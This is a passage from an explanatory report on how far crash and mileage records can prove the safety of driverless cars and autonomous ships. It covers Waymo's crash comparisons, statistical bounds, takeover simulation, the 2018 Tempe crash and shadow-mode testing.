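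Like Waymo, Aurora returns to driving with operators aboard when it adds a new capability. Before its trucks drove at night without an operator, they had delivered more than 3,000 night loads over 700,000 miles with operators aboard, according to Aurora's *The Road Never Sleeps*. Those night miles alone exceed Aurora's total driverless miles so far.

A truck driver also has duties besides driving. US rules require the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to set out warning triangles around it, which is impossible if the cab is empty. In 2026 the federal truck regulator granted an exemption that allows warning beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of safety groups and an association of independent drivers, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Aurora is also arranging for outside companies that already serve ordinary fleets to repair its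 trucks when they break down. The trucks can't yet sound their horns by themselves.

### Crashes after the driver has gone

Waymo is the only one of the three with enough driverless miles for a detailed comparison with human drivers. It could not have had this evidence when it first removed its safety drivers. Understanding Robots calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people want to know that a system is safe before it is widely used, but only wide use produces enough data to show whether it is. A system's performance with a safety driver may not predict how it will perform without one.

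Waymo's latest comparison of its crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, from September 2026, covers more than 270 million miles up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It counts every crash regardless of fault. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The first row below multiplies those rates by the mileage. The last row is calculated from the percentage and number of avoided crashes in an earlier edition by Waymo (2026), which covered 220 million miles.

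| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 182 | About 1,023 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 15 | About 404 | 96% |
| Serious or fatal injury (to March 2026) | About 3 | About 50 | 94% |

The difference in injury crashes is too large to be luck. The result for serious crashes, in the last row, is also fairly robust despite the small count. If Waymo had had twice as many, that would still be 88 percent fewer than expected. Results for a single city can rest on much less data. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.2, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

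Independent review has been limited. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, said that Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparisons, and that in its methods it gives significant attention to differences between the human and Waymo data. Her comment appeared in Waymo's announcement, and she assessed the analysis but did not repeat it. TÜV SÜD's audits did not cover crash results.

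The Los Angeles Times independently reviewed crash reports from the federal regulator. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more cars on the road. It reported another 186 in 2026 by early October. More than 80 percent of those caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. This fits Waymo's account of mostly minor crashes, but the newspaper's count includes no comparison with human drivers. Experts told the newspaper that current data on robotaxis reflect limited operating conditions.

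Some of those limits could make the comparison too favourable to Waymo. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. People kept driving there, and unless the benchmark excludes those days, it includes crashes in weather that Waymo avoided.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, so Waymo would report somewhat fewer injuries even if it drove no better. This probably explains only a small part of the gap in injuries. In the edition to March 2026, Waymo had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the same reduction as for injuries. Airbag deployment depends more on the force of the crash than on how many people are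 inside.

The comparison also measures the software and its remote operators together. If an operator's advice kept a car safe, that counts towards the car's record, and the school bus incident shows that advice can also make things worse. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about the service with its present staffing, but weaker evidence about what would happen if each operator had twice as many cars.

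It also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The department called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety.

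Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not count toward its crash rate. The company had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, and the department said the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo has since restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well, but it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

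## How much does a record without accidents prove?

Tesla claimed that its cars drove 380,000 miles without a notable incident. Safe cars could have done this, but so could fairly dangerous cars with some luck. The record alone isn't enough to tell which they were, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on how dangerous they could plausibly be.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose that failures happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per hour or per mile. The chance of getting through an exposure of n hours or miles without a failure is then

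e^(−λn).

The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. It falls to 5 percent when

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of producing a clean record. At this level of confidence, a clean record rules out an average of more than three failures over the same exposure. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how good the system was likely to be before anyone tested it.

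For Tesla's 380,000 miles, the upper limit is one notable incident per 127,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. Even if Tesla counted every injury crash as notable, its record at that point could have come from cars that have injury crashes twice as often as human drivers.

If an engine passes the US Navy's 720-hour test without a failure, the Navy can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than once per 240 hours on average. An engine that broke down every ten days on average would still pass the 30-day test about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that an engine completes at least nine out of ten such runs, the Navy would need 29 passes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If all ten ships from one of its new suppliers had the same machinery and each passed its own test, the limit would be one failure per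 2,400 hours. An engine at that limit would complete a 30-day mission only 74 percent of the time.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for engines, because parts wear out and filters clog. The formula treats 720 separate one-hour runs the same as one 720-hour run, although the long run tests wear much better.

The Navy's test ship *Nomad* covered 4,333 nautical miles autonomously. If the software made no serious mistake in that distance, the upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes is one per about 1,450 nautical miles, or three per 4,333.

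### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Harder questions and more common events change the distance enormously:

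| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the fleet really is 20 percent better and has an 80 percent chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars are safe by test-driving them before release.

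Ten years later, Waymo had come close to that distance, with 270 million miles driven by the end of June 2026. At over 4 million miles a week, it must have passed 275 million by about the middle of July.

Passing that distance would meet RAND's test only if nobody had died. Waymo's September announcement combines fatal with serious injuries and doesn't say whether there were any deaths. Each death increases the distance needed to show that the rate is no higher than 1.09:

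| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the average number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

One death wouldn't show that the cars were unsafe either. A fleet with a death rate 80 percent below the human average would still have a 45 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, and criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is sound, although it hardly affects the 11 billion miles, over which about 99 deaths would be expected. For a fleet that is 80 percent safer, however, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right because it takes 275 million miles without a death just to show that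 a fleet is no worse than average.

The benchmark is uncertain too. RAND's rate covers the whole country, including freeways and motorcycles, and motorcyclists died at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. The rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and may have changed since 2013. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, and its cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026). If the right benchmark for those roads were 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance would rise to about 375 million miles, and if it were 1.5, the distance would fall to 200 million.

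According to the website Driverless Future, RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and the number killed may have little to do with the driver. RAND's formula also requires independent events, and deaths in the same crash are not independent. By the website's figures, there are about 8 percent fewer fatal crashes than deaths, which would raise RAND's distance to roughly 300 million miles.

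Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that Waymo was no worse than the average driver at avoiding deaths, even if the human benchmark were perfectly accurate. Its evidence on injuries is far stronger, because human drivers would have caused about a thousand injury crashes over the same distance but only about three deaths.

### Why testing alone runs out

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the general problem. They discuss the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n bound, engineers would need three billion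 failure-free hours to demonstrate that a system meets the requirement, which is more than 340,000 years of running a single system.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

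t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, this observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and about one chance in 11 of another 10,000. By the same reasoning, a diesel generator that has just passed the Navy's test would have only an even chance of passing it again. Engineers should expect better odds because they already know a great deal about diesels, not because of the test.

Fixing each fault as it appears is a slow way to reach very high reliability, because frequent faults show up first. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about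 once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and apparently the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

Backup systems help less than would be expected from multiplying the systems' failure probabilities, as with the VC10's twin autopilots. Two versions of a program written by separate teams also tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some situations are hard for any program.

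A developer's past successes prove little by themselves. If a method has worked n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). On that evidence alone, a company that had safely removed its drivers in ten cities would have a 1 in 12 chance of failing in the eleventh.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if engineers built a system that failed only once per billion hours, they wouldn't know it until after a very great deal of use. They advise designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, safety software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

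Waymo's mileage doesn't refute them, since almost all of it came after Waymo removed its drivers. It does show that a fleet of thousands of cars can eventually measure rates that no test fleet could. Ship fleets are unlikely to reach that scale soon. If 30 uncrewed ships each spent half the year at sea without a serious collision, the record would still be compatible with an average of three such collisions a year across the fleet.

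### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only one fact about a car, the distance it has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian alternative replies that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. He thinks it is more realistic to work out how much the driving adds to the confidence in the vehicle's safety that the developer could justify beforehand.

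An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor can justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It fills in the rest with the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with those, and calculates the answer from the full set.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to autonomous vehicles. Suppose the target is one death per 100 million miles and an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any driving, that the car is a hundred times better than that. The assessor then needs to see 69 million miles without a death, instead of about 275 million, to be 95 percent confident that the car meets the target. The pessimistic assumption is that a car that isn't a hundred times better only just misses the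 target. Such a car would have about an even chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone, so a record without deaths over that distance roughly halves the assessor's 10 percent doubt.

That cuts the driving needed by three-quarters, but only for someone who is already very confident that the car is safe. Few people could justify 90 percent confidence that a new car will kill fewer than one person per 10 billion miles.

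### Bootstrapping

A regulator deciding whether to allow another year of operation needs to know only the chance of an accident during that year, not the failure rate for all time. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates this chance from the amount of accident-free operation so far and a prior confidence, P, that the system has no design fault that could cause an accident.

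If the system does have such a fault, let q be the chance that it causes an accident on any one trip. After T_past trips without an accident, the chance of completing another T_fut trips without one is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T_past + T_fut)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T_past)].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the worst result. That value falls in the middle, because a frequent fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for a while longer.

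For example, suppose P is 90 percent and the next stage is three times as long as all past operation. Out of 100 such systems, 90 have no dangerous fault. Of the 10 that do, about six get through the past trips without an accident, but only one or two of those six get through the next stage. That leaves about 96 systems with clean records, of which about five will have an accident in the next stage. The regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the next stage will be free of accidents.

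Bishop and colleagues calculate how far the next stage can go, at 95 percent confidence, for different values of P:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Next stage, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Low prior confidence therefore justifies only a short period of further operation. With 50 percent prior confidence, a year of safe running supports about ten more weeks. In the last row, 95 percent confidence over a hundred times the past exposure requires about 95 percent confidence at the start, so the past record adds almost nothing.

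If a system has a 90 percent chance of being free of dangerous faults and has run safely for 1,000 hours, it can run for 3,000 more, then 12,000 more, and its total passes a million hours after five steps. Each step carries a 5 percent risk, but the total risk stays below 10 percent because there is only a 10 percent chance that the system has a dangerous fault.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure faster. In one of the paper's examples, a developer with 80 percent prior confidence wants 90 percent confidence in each stage, which again allows three times the past exposure. It runs one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If it then stops expanding, those 13 car-months allow 39 more, which nine cars use up in 4.3 months. If cars instead enter service at a steady rate, each year of safe operation allows only about one more year.

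Rio Tinto's driverless trains show how the model could inform a real decision. By the end of March 2018, they had run autonomously with drivers aboard for a little over a third of the distance covered by a year's traffic on the whole network. If the regulator had been 90 percent confident beforehand, and if no driver had prevented an accident on those runs, the model would have supported the first full year without drivers at 95 percent confidence. Without a count of interventions, outsiders can't check whether drivers prevented any accidents.

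### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation depends on the prior confidence, which has to come from design reviews, simulation and closed-track tests. Engineers have badly misjudged this before. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

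They think a high chance of having no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a mining truck, such as one that brakes for obstacles, but not for a car in city traffic. For cars, they instead consider the chance that any fault is so rare it hardly matters over the next stage, which works only for a short early period. In their basic model, a single accident also reduces confidence to zero because it shows that the system has a fault. That's reasonable for a test fleet, but any large fleet of cars will eventually have an accident, even if it is much safer than human drivers.

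**Software updates.** Both the 3/n bound and the bootstrapping model assume that the system stays the same. A software problem can change it quickly, as Aurora's two bad weeks in late 2024 showed. Bishop and colleagues would let a developer keep its old record after an update if it can convincingly show that the new version is at least as safe. Otherwise, the developer would have to start again or run the new version long enough to make up the difference. Waymo's 270 million miles come from several years of changing software, so they describe an average of past versions more than the current one.

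*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much of a record carries over to a new setting, such as a new route. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting are worth about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting is easier, with adverse conditions in 9 percent of scenarios instead of 14. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding the 1,000 old ones raises confidence only from 84 to 90 percent. The example uses chosen inputs rather than fleet measurements, but it suggests that developers should discount an old record heavily even when they expect the move to be harmless.

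A long record can include little experience of the conditions that matter most. If a car drives a million miles without a failure and 5,000 of them are in fog, the limit for fog is one failure per 1,700 miles. *Nomad*'s software has no record for the Panama Canal, because people steered there. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that a record from summer is weak evidence about winter, and that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a fleet will operate. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates a separate probability of failure for each driving situation. This keeps easy miles from hiding the risk in harder conditions, but leaves less evidence for each estimate.

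**Dependent failures.** Bishop and colleagues consider it acceptable to treat accidents as independent as long as they are rare. This assumption is less reasonable when a whole fleet runs the same software and meets the same conditions, such as the floods that made Waymo pause service in May 2026. If 100 cars drive through the same storm, that counts as roughly one test of how they respond to flooding, not 100. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles in good weather and then have several accidents in one afternoon. The average accident rate may still be correct, but the chance of many accidents in one day is much higher than the formula implies.

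### More evidence from fewer miles

When there are too few accidents to judge safety, developers have three main options. They can count more common events, create dangerous situations in simulation, or expand slowly enough to limit the damage if they are wrong about safety.

Comparing ordinary crashes gives a clear result after fewer miles than comparing deaths, because crashes are much more common. TechSpot reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared police-reportable crashes over roughly 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or about 64 crashes instead of 203. Human drivers would have caused only about half a death over the same distance.

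But the difference in crashes is a poor guide to the size of the difference in serious harm. There were 68 percent fewer crashes, whereas Waymo's own comparison, through June 2026, shows 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. If crashes with serious or fatal injuries had fallen only in proportion to all crashes, there would have been about six times as many as Waymo reports. This is only a rough check, because the periods and benchmarks differ. Here the difference in crashes understates the reduction in serious harm, but it would overstate the reduction for a system that avoids small bumps and occasionally fails at high speed.

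Near misses are even more frequent, but harder to record well. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes. In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. If the log gave only the total of four errors, an assessor couldn't tell how many were dangerous. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. Their model leaves out mistakes in judging whether an intervention was necessary.

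A simulator can present rare dangers more often than real roads do. Suppose a car meets a very sharp cut-in once every 100,000 miles. A simulator can produce one every 100 miles, and engineers count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. A million simulated miles would contain 10,000 cut-ins instead of 10. This weighting is correct only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. The simulator also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to include.

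In the bootstrapping model, simulation mainly raises the prior confidence. An increase from 82 to 90 percent triples the length of the next stage, so a simulator that makes engineers overconfident would make that stage too long. Bishop and colleagues use only 80 percent in their test-fleet example, partly because they doubt that simulations are realistic enough.

Staged exposure limits the harm when the prior confidence is wrong. If a fault causes an accident once every 20 car-months, a fleet of nine cars will have one after about two months on average. A company that started with 1,000 cars would have about 50 accidents in the first month. Starting small gives much less protection against a fault that causes an accident once every 10,000 car-months. Nine cars would run for more than 90 years on average before having one, while 1,000 cars would run for ten months, so the company would probably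 discover the fault only after it had expanded.

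## Does having people aboard distort the record?

The record of a crewed trial reflects both the software and the people aboard, but the developer wants to know how the software would do without them. If local operators prevented nine out of ten of the accidents that the software would otherwise cause, a million miles without an accident would be only as strong evidence as 100,000 accident-free miles with nobody aboard. The 3/n limit on the accident rate would then be ten times too low.

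### Replaying the takeover

A real drive has only one outcome, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out, so nobody can observe what the software would have done without a takeover. Engineers estimate it with counterfactual simulation, which *VP-AutoTest* used for a single left turn and Waymo has applied to a whole year of driving.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators at the wheel, along with 65,000 miles with nobody there. Their method has three steps:

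1. They feed the car's sensor recordings, position and speed into its software and simulate its movement for a few seconds after the takeover. They use the software version that was in the car that day, because engineers had since used these same takeovers to improve it.
2. They check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user. If it doesn't, they count no contact.
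3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions, which brakes or swerves after a reaction time. If the two still touch, they count a simulated contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

The third step is necessary because other road users in the recording may be reacting to the operator's driving rather than the software's. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, and the car behind, still moving as it did in the recording, drives straight through it.

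| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Two of the simulated contacts had also happened in reality, but would have been worse without the takeover. The cars therefore had 19 real contacts with operators aboard, and the simulation added 27 that operators had apparently prevented. The real record contained about 40 percent of the total. It was even less complete for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, of which two were real and five were simulated.

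The operators also changed which kinds of crash appeared in the record. They prevented nearly all the crashes on crossing or turning paths but hardly any rear-end ones, because an operator can brake for a lorry that runs a stop sign but can do little when someone drives into the back of a stationary car. Anyone who looked only at the actual collisions would have concluded that the cars' main problem was being hit from behind.

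All this depends on how well the model predicts other people's behavior. Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reaction time can determine whether two vehicles touch. In the head-on case, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo's lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the simulated car hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. If the driver had swerved, there might have been no crash to count. Outsiders also can't easily test the models because they are Waymo's own.

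Leaving out other people's reactions would be much worse. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 recorded traffic scenes, gave the automated car a different path and replayed everyone else exactly as recorded. The car collided with another road user in 83 percent of the scenes. They picked scenes in which others would have to react, so the rate isn't typical, but takeovers often happen in scenes like these.

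*DRARL* (2025) points out that adding reactions creates a different problem, because road users who can change their behaviour may no longer do whatever caused the takeover. A simulated driver who reacts sensibly may never cut in, for example, and the engineers then lose the event they wanted to study.

It is also hard to check whether a simulated reaction is right. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* gets a correct answer by running the same simulated world twice, but the answer holds only for that world. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of how traffic would respond, showed people pairs of clips, and they preferred its reactions in 96 percent of comparisons. Viewers can judge whether a reaction looks plausible, but they can't know what a particular driver would have done. Waymo's simulations are more believable than most because they cover only a few seconds,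 in which a driver has few options besides braking and swerving.

### Takeovers that nobody needed

Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9 percent of takeovers. If the 27 contacts were less than 0.1 percent of the total, that implies more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Waymo counts every exit from automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of these were related to safety, so the raw count is a poor measure of how many crashes the operators prevented.

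Even takeovers for safety may be unnecessary. Researchers interviewed Tesla owners for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023). These owners supervise their cars' driver assistance without a test driver's training. Some took over before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car, so they never found out whether it would have completed the manoeuvre safely. Another owner was convinced that they would have crashed head-on if they had reacted half a second later.

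Interventions can also become less frequent because the remote operators have improved. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyses 183 occasions when a safety driver in the car intervened while a remote operator was driving it. Safety drivers intervened significantly more often with beginners than with experienced remote operators, and most of the improvement came in the first 500 km. A drop in interventions during a remote-driving trial may therefore mean only that the operators have had practice. If the company then hires new operators to expand the service, they will need more interventions than its earlier record suggests.

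Needless takeovers inflate the takeover count, which makes a system look worse than it is. People aboard also prevent some crashes, which lowers the crash count and makes the system look better than it is. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different counts.

### The crew's other jobs

A ship's crew also distorts the record by doing jobs that a percentage for autonomous steering leaves out. The crew may record some of this work in maintenance paperwork, but this work doesn't lower the percentage.

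Kooij and Hekkenberg (2021) listed these jobs in *Identification of a task-based implementation path for unmanned autonomous ships*, after a field study on the *Endurance*, a container ship that sails between European ports. They checked the list with seafarers and teachers at maritime academies, then grouped the tasks into ten clusters, each of which a company could replace with a single solution. Besides navigation, the clusters include mooring, engine-room maintenance, deck maintenance, refuelling and securing the cargo.

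Mooring takes seven of the deck crew, who work in pairs under supervision because the ropes are dangerous. The crew check the container lashings at least once a day, because vibration loosens them, and the refrigerated containers twice a day. The engine room can run unattended for several hours, but seafarers told Kooij and Hekkenberg that its equipment still breaks down far too often for a ship to sail reliably without engineers.

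They then used an algorithm to find the cheapest crew that could do the remaining tasks for each of the 1,024 combinations of clusters. The ship normally has a crew of 11. If software takes over all the navigation in open water, the ship still needs nine people for arrival, departure and cargo work, and the owner saves about €5,600 of the €97,800 monthly crew cost. The ship's records could therefore show software steering for well over 90 percent of a long voyage, even though crew costs had fallen by only about 6 percent.

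In the sequence that Kooij and Hekkenberg consider most plausible, the last two people aboard are engineers. The exact order depends on their estimates of when each technology will be ready, and they say a company could start with other clusters. Their estimates assume that people will do one another's jobs, which isn't usual on the ships they studied.

Norwegian researchers reached a similar conclusion about engines. In *Analyzing the Feasibility of an Unmanned Cargo Ship for Different Operational Phases*, Røstum Bellingmo, Wille and colleagues used interviews with suppliers, authorities and a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships, to rate each task separately for port, coastal water and deep sea. In 2023 they thought autonomous navigation could become feasible within five years, most easily in the deep sea, but that propulsion without a crew on long voyages would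 not. They also found no general way to secure containers without people during a voyage. Small ships can hold containers in fixed frames, but the stacks on large ships are too high for this.

Software therefore builds up a good steering record most easily on the open ocean, where a ship also most needs someone aboard who can fix the engine. More ocean miles will raise the percentage but won't show whether the ship could operate without its engineers.

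### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Local operators often don't notice when something goes wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave people the cases that were too difficult to automate. The operator therefore gets less practice and has to take over when the job is hardest.

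Research since then supports her concern about monitoring. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they notice fewer of them when failures are rare. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See reviewed, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, even the better-performing group missed nearly half the failures.

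This makes a falling number of takeovers hard to interpret. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in its first year of testing and its operators catch 90. The next year, better software makes only 50, but the operators have relaxed and catch 35. Takeovers have fallen by 61 percent, but uncaught mistakes have risen from 10 to 15.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

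| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that isn't in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
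| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Takes the steering wheel |

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

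The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

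The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed the company. Uber had designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second in an emergency because of concerns about false alarms. If the car couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits, the software wouldn't brake hard even to reduce the impact. The safety driver was supposed to act instead, but the car didn't warn her when that second began.

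Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its braking system on, varying how the woman walked and assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

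About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. When testing resumed that December, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

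Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time, either the software happened to track the person well enough or the operator intervened. The number of completed runs doesn't show which, so it could grow for years without exposing the problem.

The safety driver was also part of the car's emergency design. Uber couldn't have made the car driverless just by removing her. It would also have had to change how the software brakes, so the old record would have described a different system.

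Takeovers can cause crashes too. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming car and steered into a parked one. The record can't show whether the software would have done better.

### Shadow mode has the opposite problem

In shadow mode, the human is driving and has a reason to pay attention, which avoids much of the monitoring problem. If Uber had compared its software with human drivers this way, the log could have shown each time a driver braked for someone crossing the road while the software planned to carry on.

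But in shadow mode the software's choices never change the situation, so its errors can't compound. Suppose its steering would move a car 5 cm to the right every second. The human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and each second's calculation starts from there, so the log shows the same 5 cm error each second, which looks harmless. With the software in control, the car would be a metre off course after 20 seconds unless the software corrected itself. It might also be less able to do so, because it learned from human drivers, who rarely get into that position.

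On a ship, a mistake can take longer to have consequences. Software might propose a turn that keeps well clear of a ferry but leads towards shallow water ten minutes later. If the officer on watch makes a different turn, the log contains one disagreement, and the software continues from the officer's safer position without having to recover from its own mistake.

*RealEngine* (2025) found that driving software scored lower when it drove step by step, continuing from wherever its last decision had taken it, than when it predicted a whole path from a recorded scene. The size of the difference varied between systems. Both tests took place in simulation, and the other traffic didn't react, so the results don't show how large the difference would be on a real road.

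### Which arrangement corrects which distortion

Shadow mode and crewed trials partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but neither shows what happens when the crew stop doing their other jobs.

| Distortion | What helps | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
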